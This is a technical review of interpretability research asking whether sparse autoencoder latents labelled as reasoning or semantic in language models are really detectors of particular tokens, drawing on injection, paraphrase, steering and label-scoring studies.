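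The comparison group also makes 0.39 hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues call all the other latents "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. But that group includes latents for word fragments that failed only the complete-word rule, and it would also include a latent for the Byzantine Empire, because such a latent fires on many different words.

Two other checks gave similar results:

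- The automatic label contained the top-activating token for 64% of single-token latents and 8% of the others. These labels come from top-activating texts, however, so this check is less independent of the activations than Cho and colleagues suggest.
- The decoder direction promoted the latent's own top-activating token more than any other for 89% of single-token latents and 12% of the others. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so a direction close to a token's embedding will tend to promote that token anyway. This result largely repeats the cosine result.

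Cho and colleagues use the cosine as a second detector for dictionaries where the first one fails. They apply the gap formula to each latent's two highest cosines with vocabulary items. For example, cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 give a gap of 0.5. A latent passes if its gap is above the 99th percentile for its layer and its highest cosine is above 0.2.

The two detectors can give very different results. The one based on activations found almost no single-token latents in Llama Scope, while the one based on directions found 2,872 in the Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries. Cho and colleagues attribute this to Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU, which changed its activations. All 2,872 latents fired on their supposed token at least once in 4,096 passages, but a latent could do that and still miss most occurrences of the token or fire on many other tokens.

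The percentile rule also limits how many latents the detector can find, since no more than about 1% of a layer's latents can be above the 99th percentile. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the detector found 328 latents out of 32,768, which is the maximum. The detector can identify which latents in a layer are most closely tied to one embedding, but its counts can't show that token latents are common.

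Cho and colleagues used zero-ablation to test whether these latents affect the model. They subtracted a latent's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the logit of its token. In 178 of 208 layers across several models and dictionaries, the logit fell significantly more than when they ablated control latents of similar activation strength.

Part of this effect comes from the direction alone. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single-token latent lowered the logit by 1.91 on average. Removing control latents, chosen because their directions were the closest available to the same embeddings, lowered it by 1.32. The single-token latents had a significantly stronger effect than the controls in eight of the nine layers tested this way, so direction doesn't explain the whole effect. But ablation only measures a latent's effect when it fires, and a latent can promote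 "import" without firing on every "import".

The detector based on directions may have misclassified two latents for "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. It classified both as single-token latents, but their automatic labels are "the word et" in Gemma Scope and "et al. citation abbreviation" in a BatchTopK dictionary. If those labels are roughly right, the latents fire on "al" in the citation phrase "et al." but not when it is a Spanish word or part of an Arabic name, which would make them token-in-context latents.

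Encoder weights would be better than decoder weights for finding what makes a latent fire. Dooms and Wilhelm compare encoder weights with the vectors the model produces for isolated tokens at the same layer. Using the same layer also avoids comparing a deep layer's weights with the input embeddings, which they match less well as depth increases.

### What a "semantic" latent means in the weight-based account

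Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use weights to look for what they call semantic latents. The name is misleading for anyone who expects "semantic" to be the opposite of "lexical". Their method gives every vocabulary item a score for each latent, in one of two ways:

$$\ell_U = \text{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U \qquad\qquad \ell_E = e_i\,W_E^{\top}$$

The first score measures how strongly the decoder direction $d_i$ promotes each token through the model's output matrix $W_U$, after the usual rescaling. The second measures how well the latent's encoder weights $e_i$ match each token's embedding in $W_E$. A latent is "semantic" if it meets three conditions:

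1. Its top ten tokens have similar spellings.
2. The embeddings of those ten tokens have high cosines with each other.
3. The scores of its top 100 tokens have low entropy, so that a few tokens stand out.

The spelling condition uses edit distance, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\text{distance}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

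and the measure is the average over all pairs. "http" and "https" differ by one letter out of five, so their similarity is 0.8. "Red" and "blue" in lower case have a distance of 4 and a similarity of 0. A latent that promotes the spellings of one web prefix is thus more likely to count as semantic than one that promotes a range of colours. Liu and Deng themselves describe the top tokens of a semantic latent as mostly lexical variants of the same underlying concept.

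Not all the latents that pass are of this kind. One in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "your" along with its equivalents in Lithuanian, Thai and Korean, so its output follows a meaning across languages. Another promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "cold". Latents like these can pass because the spelling threshold is fairly low. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's latents necessarily meet each condition. Moving the thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile cuts the average share of semantic latents in Gemma-2-9B from about 50% to 10%.

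To validate the criterion, they showed a language model the top five tokens of each latent and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the sample left out the difficult cases, because it contained only latents that met all three conditions or none. The model also didn't see the texts that activated the latents. Five spellings of "Paris" have one coherent meaning, so a correct "yes" doesn't distinguish a token latent from a concept latent.

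Under the output version of the score, a latent that fires on "New" and promotes "York", "york" and "YORK" could count as semantic because of a word it never fires on. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose input and output matrices differ, the two versions pick out latents at opposite ends of the model. "Semantic" in this literature therefore describes how tightly a latent's associated tokens cluster, and many latents called semantic are lexical in the sense used here.

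### The same token in different contexts

Purity, entropy and concentration describe which tokens a latent fires on, and they fail in the same two ways. The table gives values for four invented latents, each firing with equal strength on all its tokens. The last two columns give the share of occurrences on which the latent fires in each of two contexts. For "import", the contexts are Python code and an article about trade. For colour words, they are sentences such as "the door was green" and sentences such as "the recruits were green", where "green" means inexperienced.

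| The latent fires on | Entropy | Activation on top 30 tokens | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every "import" | 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "import" in Python only | 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 16 colour words in any sense | 4 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 colour words as colours only | 4 bits | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first two latents have identical spreads, so a spread-based measure would classify the Python latent as a plain token latent. The last two also have identical spreads, although one responds to a list of words and the other to what the words mean. Their entropy of 4 bits makes both look more conceptual than the "import" latents, which is wrong for the word-list latent.

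Both failures occur among the first 21 latents of the res-jb dictionary for layer 8, which Dooms and Wilhelm classified by hand. The latent for "s" after a number puts nearly all its activation on one token, so its entropy is close to zero, but it also depends on the previous token. Another latent fires on "weeks", "months" and "years". An even spread over those words gives an entropy of 1.58 bits, but a list of the three predicts its firing as well as a label such as "periods of time" does.

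A spread over many tokens is therefore not evidence of a concept. The columns that separate the latents in each pair compare how often a latent fires on the same token in different contexts. If $N_{t,c}$ is the number of times token $t$ occurs in context $c$, the quantity to compare is

$$r_i(t,c) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } t \text{ in } c \text{ on which latent } i \text{ fires}}{N_{t,c}}$$

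Calculating it requires the occurrences on which the latent does not activate, which lists of top-activating examples omit. Smith's comparison of the dollar sign in LaTeX with the dollar sign in sums of money was a small version of this test.

The comparison depends on well-chosen contexts. Someone who compared "import" in two Python programs would find no difference and might conclude that the latent ignores context. The comparison also covers only the tokens that the researcher thinks to include. The last latent in the table responds to sense, but the table doesn't show whether it would fire on "the shade of a ripe tomato", which contains none of its 16 words.

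## What happens when the words change and the meaning stays, or the reverse?

Comparing a latent's response to the same token in different contexts requires a corpus that contains suitable contexts. Researchers can also write the texts themselves, inserting the words that most activate a latent into text that lacks the meaning its label describes. If the latent still fires, those words are sufficient to activate it. Researchers can also paraphrase a text to change its wording but keep its meaning. If the latent still fires, the original words were not necessary.

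Neither edit alone can reliably distinguish a token latent from a concept latent. If a latent fires on "wait" only in corrections, it will stay off when "wait" is inserted into a museum sign. A latent for abandoned plans would also stay off, so insertion can't distinguish the two. A paraphrase can miss a latent that fires on a list of words, because the new wording may include another word on the list and keep the latent active.

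Ma and colleagues applied both edits, one after the other, to latents that appeared to represent reasoning.

### Inserting the words without the meaning

To find candidates, they ran each model on 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text from the Pile, a large English corpus. Each passage was 64 tokens long at most. They used two sets of reasoning passages, one from solutions to difficult mathematics problems (s1K-1.1) and one from answers to questions on many subjects (General Inquiry). For each latent they recorded the highest activation in each passage, then calculated Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread:

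$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{general}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The candidates were the 100 latents with the highest $d$. Selecting them this way favours latents that respond to cue words, because passages of reasoning share vocabulary as well as reasoning.

The study covers 22 configurations. Fourteen form the main experiment: three layers of Gemma-3-12B, three of Gemma-3-4B and one of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each with both sets of reasoning passages. Six more cover one layer each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. The other two each repeat a main configuration but rank the candidates by a different method.

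For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the single tokens, two-token sequences, and three-token sequences with the highest average activation in the reasoning passages. They then inserted some of these into 500 passages from the Pile in eight ways. Four used three single tokens, placed at the start of the passage, at intervals through it, in place of existing words, or in a list with commas. The other four used short sequences, or tokens together with the ones that usually come before them.

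They calculated $d$ again, this time between the altered and the unaltered passages, and used the largest of each latent's eight values to classify it as "token-driven" (0.8 or more, a large effect), "partially token-driven" (0.5 to 0.8), "weakly token-driven" (0.2 to 0.5) or "context-dependent" (below 0.2). The table gives their total results for each model, over all layers and both sets of passages.

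| Model | Candidates | Large effect | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 600 | 37.3% | 11.2% | 18.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 600 | 53.2% | 12.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 35.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 31.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 178 | 6.7% | 6.2% | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% | 50.5% |

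Between 45% and 90% of candidates in the main configurations respond to injection. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, reported 59% to 94%. Both ranges include small effects. The share of candidates with a large effect ranges from 23% in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B to 66% in layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B, both on the mathematics passages. Across all 1,400 candidates in the main experiment, 44% show a large effect.

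The Gemma 2 models are an exception, since only 1% to 8% of their candidates show a large effect in any configuration. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 tests differ in model, dictionary and layer depth, so the cause is unclear. Inserted words therefore strongly activate a large share of "reasoning" latents in some models and dictionaries but not in others.

### How much does a response to injection show?

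Suppose a latent's highest activation in a passage is always either 10 or 0, and it fires in 10% of unaltered passages. If it fires in 17% of the altered ones, $d$ is about 0.2, which is enough for "weakly token-driven", even though the inserted words made a difference in only seven passages out of every hundred. For $d$ to reach 0.8, the latent would have to fire in about 43% of the altered passages, so even a "token-driven" latent can stay off in more than half of the passages that contain its top tokens.

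Taking the largest of eight values also raises the count, mainly because a latent has to respond to only one of the eight kinds of insertion. A latent that ignores single tokens but fires on a three-token phrase gets the same class as one that fires on a single word. Both are lexical, but "token-driven" is a misleading name for the latent that needs the phrase. Chance adds little to the count. With 500 passages in each group, the value for a latent that ignores the inserted text should vary by only about 0.06 around zero, so even the largest of eight values would rarely reach 0.2.

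Some latents may also respond differently to the altered and unaltered passages because three stray tokens at the start of a news report are strange. Inserting three unrelated tokens would show how large this effect is.

The results for activation strength are similarly mixed. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, on the mathematics passages, the candidates' average activation was 417 on unaltered text, 550 after injection and 558 on real reasoning. Ma and colleagues conclude that injection brings the latents level with real reasoning, but the medians are 26, 69 and 144. Injection closes 94% of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning when measured by the average, but only 36% when measured by the median. A few latents with very large activations probably dominate the average.

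Some stronger evidence for the lexical reading comes from the size of the injection effect. In eight of the fourteen main configurations, the average effect of injection was larger than the average difference between reasoning and general text that had made these latents candidates. In layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B, on the mathematics passages, $d$ was 1.47 for injection and 0.89 for the difference between text types. The comparison slightly favors injection because each latent contributes its best result out of eight, but inserting a few words clearly had a large effect.

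Injection results also differ from what token concentration, the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens, would suggest. Candidates from the General Inquiry passages had a higher average concentration than those from the mathematics passages in all seven layers, but fewer of them were token-driven in six of the seven. The lowest average concentration in the main experiment, 0.40, was in layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B on mathematics, where 58 of the 100 candidates were token-driven. The highest, 0.71, was in layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B on General Inquiry, where 29 were. A latent that activates mostly on a few tokens in one corpus may still need those tokens to appear in a particular context.

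Injection also works better for concepts that are activities, such as reasoning, than for subjects. Adding "therefore" to a recipe does not make it an argument, so a latent that fires on the result is probably tracking the word. But adding "Constantinople" to a recipe does introduce a reference to the city, so a true concept latent for the Byzantine Empire might fire on it, and the test would wrongly class that latent as token-driven. For latents about subjects, a paraphrase or a second sense of the same word is more informative.

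### Searching for counterexamples

The latents that did not respond to injection went on to a second test, with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looking for counterexamples. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these latents from each configuration. For each one they gave Gemini the top tokens and phrases, several reasoning passages that strongly activated the latent, and the activation on every token of those passages. Each round then had three steps:

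1. Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what the latent detects.
2. It wrote five passages that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the latent's top reasoning passages that kept the meaning but avoided the pattern.
3. The researchers ran all ten passages through the original model and measured the latent's highest activation in each.

A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half of the latent's maximum on the reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then reviewed all the evidence and classified the latent.

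In the January version, the false negatives were newly written pieces of reasoning that avoided the pattern. That was a harsher test for specialised latents, because a latent for backtracking should not activate on reasoning that contains no backtracking. Paraphrasing a latent's top passages tests it more fairly.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents from the main experiment as genuine reasoning latents, with high confidence in 236 cases. None of the 117 latents from the additional models or the nine more from the alternative rankings qualified either.

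Latent 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B is a typical case. One of its top passages is a sum about Olivia, who has 7 marbles and finds 2 more. Gemini said the latent detects the phrase "First, I need to" and activates on "I". One false positive began "First, I need to wipe the table". Gemini reported an activation of about 677 on chores like this, the same as on the reasoning passages. The latent was off or very nearly off on the paraphrase, which began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and reached the correct total of 9.

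This latent is lexical, although injection had classed it as context-dependent. Each insertion used only one of the latent's top ten three-token sequences, so it could easily have missed the right phrase. Gemini's description is also slightly wrong. If the activation is on "I", it cannot depend on "need to", because the model has not yet processed those words. "I" after an opening "First," would be a better description.

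The 248 verdicts are not fully independent, because a dictionary with many latents for one style of writing will produce many similar failures. In the configuration that includes latent 4010, Gemini also described latent 13167 as a detector for "First, I need to". Most of the other 18 descriptions in that configuration involve similar wording, such as a planning phrase with "I should" or the comma before "I need to".

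Changing the subject matter is a rougher version of the paraphrase test. A latent for reasoning in general should rank high on both mathematics and everyday questions, but the two lists of 100 candidates shared only 11 to 32 latents in each Gemma 3 layer. A general latent could still be absent from one list because it ranked just below the cut-off.

### Could any latent have passed?

Almost any latent may fail a search that continues until it finds counterexamples. The obvious safeguard is to run the same search on a positive control, a latent already known to represent a concept, and check that it passes. Ma and colleagues do not report such a control.

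A real concept latent could be quite reliable and still fail this half of the search. Suppose it stays on for 90% of good paraphrases. Ten rounds produce 50 paraphrases, and only three failures are needed. If the paraphrases fail independently, the chance of at least three failures is about 89%. Even if the latent stays on for 95% of good paraphrases, the chance is about 46%.

However, most of the latents failed much faster than this. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents (they give 248 elsewhere and don't explain the difference), and 75% of them needed only one or two rounds, which is at most ten paraphrases. A latent that stays on for 90% of paraphrases would fail on at least three of the first ten only about 7% of the time. Gemini was looking for weak points, so its paraphrases weren't a random sample, but the speed suggests that most of these latents depended on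 wording.

The quality of the counterexamples is also a concern. The researchers' definition of reasoning includes deliberate planning, yet some of the false positives are plans. One for latent 14872 is about assembling a bookshelf and contains the words "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", so a planning latent ought to fire on it. Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem. In a top passage for latent 491, a writer works out how to discuss the ethics of AI, but the paraphrase only states where the ethical risks are greatest. It keeps the subject but drops the planning, so a planning latent ought not to fire on it.

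Other counterexamples avoid both problems. Latent 1148 fires on passages in which someone breaks a problem into parts. It also fired on a software announcement that used "break down" for a settings menu, and it was nearly off on a paraphrase that kept the idea but contained the words "I will split the big task into smaller bits". This latent fails as a concept latent for breaking down problems, even without the bookshelf example.

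The search therefore gives good evidence that these latents do not represent reasoning in general. It gives weaker evidence that none of them represents something narrower, such as a writer announcing their next steps, because many of the edits removed those announcements.

*Beyond Token Scale* comes closest to a positive control, though it used a different model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and a fixed set of rewrites instead of an open-ended search. It looked for latents for five relations: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. It fixed the latents and activation cut-offs before testing. One set of rewrites removed the cue words but kept the relation, and another kept the cue words but removed the relation.

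After backtracking passages were rewritten to remove their cue words, the latents chosen from two token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5% of them. The latent from a Mean-Chunk dictionary, which encodes the average of the activations over a whole passage, detected 66%, so the rewrites preserved something that a single latent can detect. Temporal, one of the two token-level dictionaries, had the highest recall of any dictionary on the original passages, so good detection of reasoning in ordinary text was a poor guide to detection without the usual words.

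The paper's combined score is less informative. It averages the detection rate on reasoning passages without cue words and the rejection rate on passages with cue words but no reasoning, so a latent that never fires scores 50%. The BatchTopK dictionary scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. Temporal's latents must still have fired on at least 48% of the passages with cue words but no reasoning, because a lower rate would have put its score above 25.9% even with no correct detections.

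This result doesn't validate the Gemini search, which might still reject the Mean-Chunk latent. A latent that misses a third of the rewritten passages would probably produce three false negatives within a few rounds. The result also doesn't show that any individual token's vector contains a backtracking direction, because the average combines evidence from many positions.

### The evidence from steering

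Researchers who report reasoning latents mostly rely instead on how the model's answers change when they amplify a latent. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that amplifying their latents raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and lengthened the reasoning traces by 20.5%. They also report that the latents are present only in models with reasoning abilities.

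The DeepSeek dictionary in the injection tests came from the work of Galichin and colleagues, but the tests did not necessarily cover the same latents. Ma and colleagues chose theirs by comparing reasoning with general text. By their account, Galichin and colleagues start from a vocabulary associated with reasoning and look for latents that activate selectively on it. Choosing latents this way makes it more plausible that they respond to particular words, but does not prove it. Galichin and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the injection and paraphrase results.

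Their findings are compatible with lexical latents in any case. A model trained to reason may use "wait" to introduce corrections, and might develop a latent for that use which other models lack. Amplifying the latent could improve the model's answers by making it write "wait" more often. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a model's end-of-thinking token with "wait" substantially raised its accuracy on competition mathematics.

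Steering results also depend on how researchers choose the latents. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first selects latents that promote keywords for a reasoning strategy, which removes over 99% of the dictionary, and then ranks the rest by how well they control the model. Steering with these latents raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Because the selection begins with the words the latents promote, this gain doesn't show that they represent the strategy independently of its vocabulary.

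In a small test, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B by amplifying each of three latents from layer 22. Accuracy on 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering. It fell to 20% with one latent and 10% with another, and did not change with the third. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell with all three. The researchers tested only one strength, twice the latent's highest observed activation, which could disrupt a model whatever the latent represents. The drops are therefore weak evidence about whether the latents are conceptual, and the researchers themselves treat steering as an unreliable indicator.

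In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran two Pythia models on mathematics word problems, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, and moved a small set of latent activations from the first run into the second. This raised the log-probability of the answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the smaller Pythia-70M. The increase is evidence that the larger model's latents carry something useful for the task, but that content could still be tied to particular words in the prompt. Testing this would require repeating the transfer with a paraphrased prompt.

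Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual latents chosen by comparing two kinds of text. They don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents, or that some latents respond partly to a cue word and partly to the reasoning around it. Both edits might reduce a mixed latent's activation without removing it, and a test with only two outcomes would not show this.

### One word in two senses

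Words with several meanings allow a more controlled edit, because the token stays the same while its sense changes. For example, "bank" means different things in "she paid the cheque into the bank" and "they fished from the bank". *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) proposes evaluating dictionaries this way. It cites the Word-in-Context dataset, which contains pairs of sentences that share a word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others.

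The pairs with the same sense are as important as the others. A latent that fires in the sentence about the cheque but not in the one about fishing might detect the sense of "bank" or some other difference between the sentences. If it also fires in "the bank raised its interest rate" and "the bank on the corner has closed", the sense becomes a better explanation. If it fires in only one of these, it may respond to a narrower context, such as news about the economy.

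This test avoids the problem with "Constantinople", where inserting the word also adds its meaning. Both sentences contain "bank", and only one is about money. But the test covers only one of the two conditions for a concept latent. A latent for "bank" in its financial sense would pass even if it never fired on "lender" or "building society". That would make it a token-in-context latent, and we would need a second set of sentences with those other words to distinguish it from a latent for financial institutions.

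*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes earlier work on grammar that used minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single property, such as "the dog sleeps" and "the dogs sleep". It reports that this work found latents that match categories of word form and sentence structure. A plural latent that fired on "dogs", "mice" and "children" would not be tied to one token, but it might still follow the form of the word rather than the number of things. "Sheep" could help separate the two because its singular and plural forms are the same, as long as earlier words in the sentence show whether there is one animal or several.

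Researchers can also use both kinds of edit to find directions. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) looks for directions in a model's activations that respond to changes in meaning and stay stable when only the wording changes. Edits used to choose a direction can't serve as an independent test of it, so the test would need new paraphrases, preferably with words that did not appear in the original set.

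## Why do token latents receive conceptual labels?

A lexical latent can receive a conceptual label at several points in the short procedure that generates labels automatically. For example, the label for one latent in layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B, the largest model that Heap and colleagues studied, begins "Nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business". In the three examples that accompany the label, the latent fires on "Development" in the names of the Economic Development Transportation Fund, the Williamsburg Economic Development Authority and the Economic Development Corporation. It also fires on "Authority" in the second name. A label such as "'Development' after 'Economic' in an official name" would fit these examples more closely.

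### From examples to a label

Many labelling pipelines use only the examples that activate a latent most strongly, and sometimes there are few of them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how labelling choices affect label scores, builds each label from the ten sentences with the highest activation. The study had to sample 2,000 latents from a dictionary for the model Apertus-8B to get about 250 that were active enough in its corpus. A latent needed only one active sentence to qualify, so some labels were based on fewer than ten sentences.

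The top-activating examples tend to share a topic as well as a word. "Economic Development" occurs mostly in writing about business and local government, so the three passages can't show whether the latent depends on the phrase, the topic or both. A passage on the same topic without the phrase, such as "the region's output grew by 3%", would help to settle this. But if the latent is lexical, it won't activate on that passage, so the passage won't appear in any list of top-activating examples.

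The explainer, the language model that writes the label, reads whole passages and looks for what they have in common. Some of Heap and colleagues' labels begin with "The token", so their explainer apparently could identify the active token. Even so, it often described the topic of the passages or the usual meaning of the word. Their paper shows two randomly sampled latents for each of several layers of Pythia-6.9B, for both the trained model and versions with random weights. Five of these latents appear below, with shortened labels.

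| Model and layer | The examples fire on | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 0 | "Kre" in names such as "Kreikas" and "Kreber" | words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or renewal | 0.961 |
| Trained, layer 4 | "Black", as in "Black Panthers" | the colour black | 0.993 |
| Random, layer 12 | "hand" | body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.917 |
| Random, layer 0 | "rules" | established guidelines, regulations or standards | 0.842 |
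| Random, layer 24 | "vegetables" | the word "vegetables" | 0.960 |

The "hand" latent comes from a model whose layers have learned nothing, and three of its five examples contain the phrase "on the other hand", where the word doesn't refer to a body part. The explainer seems to have supplied the meaning from its own knowledge of English. The same explainer can also just name the word, as it did with the "vegetables" label.

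The scores in the table come from a test called fuzzing. A second language model, the scorer, receives the label and some passages with one or more tokens marked. The marked tokens activate the latent in some passages but not in others, and the scorer has to identify the passages where they do. In a related test, detection, the scorer receives whole passages and has to identify the ones that activate the latent. Heap and colleagues summarise the answers as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active example ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

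Fuzzing can easily give a wrong label a high score. "Hand" is a body part, so a scorer with the label "body parts" will accept a passage in which "hand" is marked. It will reject most passages in which other tokens are marked, because few randomly chosen tokens are body parts. Marking "elbow" or "foot" would expose the mistake, since the "hand" latent is presumably inactive on those words, but a random sample of inactive tokens will contain very few of them.

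### A word detector that looks like a reasoning latent

Researchers also name latents by comparing two kinds of text, as Ma and colleagues did to find their candidate "reasoning" latents. The following invented example shows how a latent for a single word can do well in such a comparison.

A latent fires on every "wait" with the same strength and on nothing else. In a corpus of 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 other texts, "wait" appears in 300 of the reasoning texts (30%) and 20 of the others (2%). The strength of the activation cancels out of Cohen's $d$, which leaves

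$$d = \frac{0.30 - 0.02}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}} = \frac{0.28}{0.339} \approx 0.83$$

This is a large effect by the usual convention. Ma and colleagues report that the average $d$ of the top 100 candidates ranges from 0.675 to 1.043 across their fourteen main configurations. If a single-word detector's rate in other text stays at 2%, its $d$ covers that range as its rate in reasoning text rises from about 23% to 40%.

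The same latent has an AUROC of only 0.64. A random reasoning text scores higher than a random other text when the latent fires only on the first, which happens with probability 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294. The texts tie with probability 0.692, and ties count as half, which gives 0.294 + 0.346 = 0.64. The two measures differ because $d$ can be large even when a latent misses 70% of reasoning texts. Ma and colleagues also ranked latents by AUROC and found similar results, as expected, because that ranking would still favour common cue words.

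A latent that fired in 95% of reasoning texts and 2% of others would have a $d$ of about 5. The reported averages are far below that, so most of the candidates are probably not reliable detectors of reasoning in general. The comparison is rough because real activations vary in strength, which lowers $d$, and because a 64-token passage may contain little reasoning. The values also don't prove that the candidates are lexical. A concept latent for backtracking would have the same $d$ as the "wait" latent if backtracking occurred in 30% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the others.

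The same numbers show how a false label can score fairly well. The latent fires in 320 texts, and 300 of them (94%) contain reasoning, so an explainer that reads ten of them will usually find reasoning in nine or ten and may well write "step-by-step reasoning" as the label. In a detection test on the same corpus, a scorer using this label will classify 94% of the active texts correctly. It will also classify about 58% of the inactive texts correctly, because 980 of the 1,680 texts without "wait" contain no reasoning. The average of the two rates is 76%.

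That would look like a normal result. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) introduced the fuzzing and detection tests, and its labels for a Gemma-2-9B dictionary typically had detection scores between 0.71 and 0.74. The label "the word 'wait'" would score 100% in the invented case, so the test does give the right label a higher score. But a pipeline that writes and scores only one label per latent never compares the two.

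### Label scores for models with random weights

If a simple word detector can earn a high label score, then a model that has learned nothing should be able to produce high scores too. Heap and colleagues tested this with five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of each model in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
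- a model with random weights and random token embeddings, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones;
- a model with random weights that keeps the trained embeddings;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the noise control, which is the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding.

Llama-3.1-70B wrote and scored labels for 100 latents sampled from each dictionary. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. Standard measures of how well the dictionaries rebuilt the activations were also often more similar between the trained and random models than between either and the control.

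The paper shows 16 individual latents for each version of Pythia-6.9B, and the table below gives their averages. Token entropy, which is low when a latent's activation falls on few tokens, seems to range from 0 to 1 here.

| Version | Average label score | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
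| Before training | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Token detectors would explain this pattern. In all three random versions, "hand" starts from the same vector every time it occurs. The random layers probably alter that vector in much the same way each time, so the vectors at different occurrences of "hand" stay close together. An SAE can then represent them efficiently with a dedicated latent. The explainer can easily describe such a latent and the scorer can easily recognise its token, although the model has learned nothing about hands. The control has no such consistent vectors, which explains its low scores.

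Heap and colleagues also used toy models to study why SAEs find so much structure in random networks. They found some evidence that random layers preserve the sparse structure of their input and some that the layers add to it, but left open which effect matters more.

The trained and random models have similar averages, but their latents differ clearly in token entropy, as the table suggests. In the random versions, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels, which makes sense if only latents for one or two tokens are easy to describe. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Those latents are the best candidates for concept latents, but they can't be seen in an average over the whole dictionary.

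Heap and colleagues say that the gap in label scores between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew, and that randomised versions of smaller models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low. However, they describe the 70M curves as similar in their captions, so the gap may be modest even at that size. They also note that Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its label scores. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned, particularly in a larger model, though the dictionary may still have captured something.

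In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs had an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The version that matched full training on label scores had a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction could move as long as its cosine with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. This limit still leaves plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that vector. Two random vectors in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The result is good evidence that label scores change little even when a dictionary changes a lot, but weaker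 evidence that random directions are as interpretable as learned ones.

### How often do labels name the token?

Not all token latents receive conceptual labels. Cho and colleagues found that the labels of 64% of their single-token latents included the top-activating token, compared with 8% for other latents. The 64% falls to 52% with their loosest criteria for single-token latents and rises to 81% with their strictest. Stricter criteria select latents whose top examples have little in common except one word, so the explainer has fewer other things to describe.

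The remaining 36% is about 130 latents, but not all of them have wrong labels, and some of the 64% probably do. A label that mentions objects "held in the hand" would pass this check because it contains the word "hand", even though it describes the wrong thing. A label such as "guidelines and regulations" for the word "rules" would fail, although it is close in meaning.

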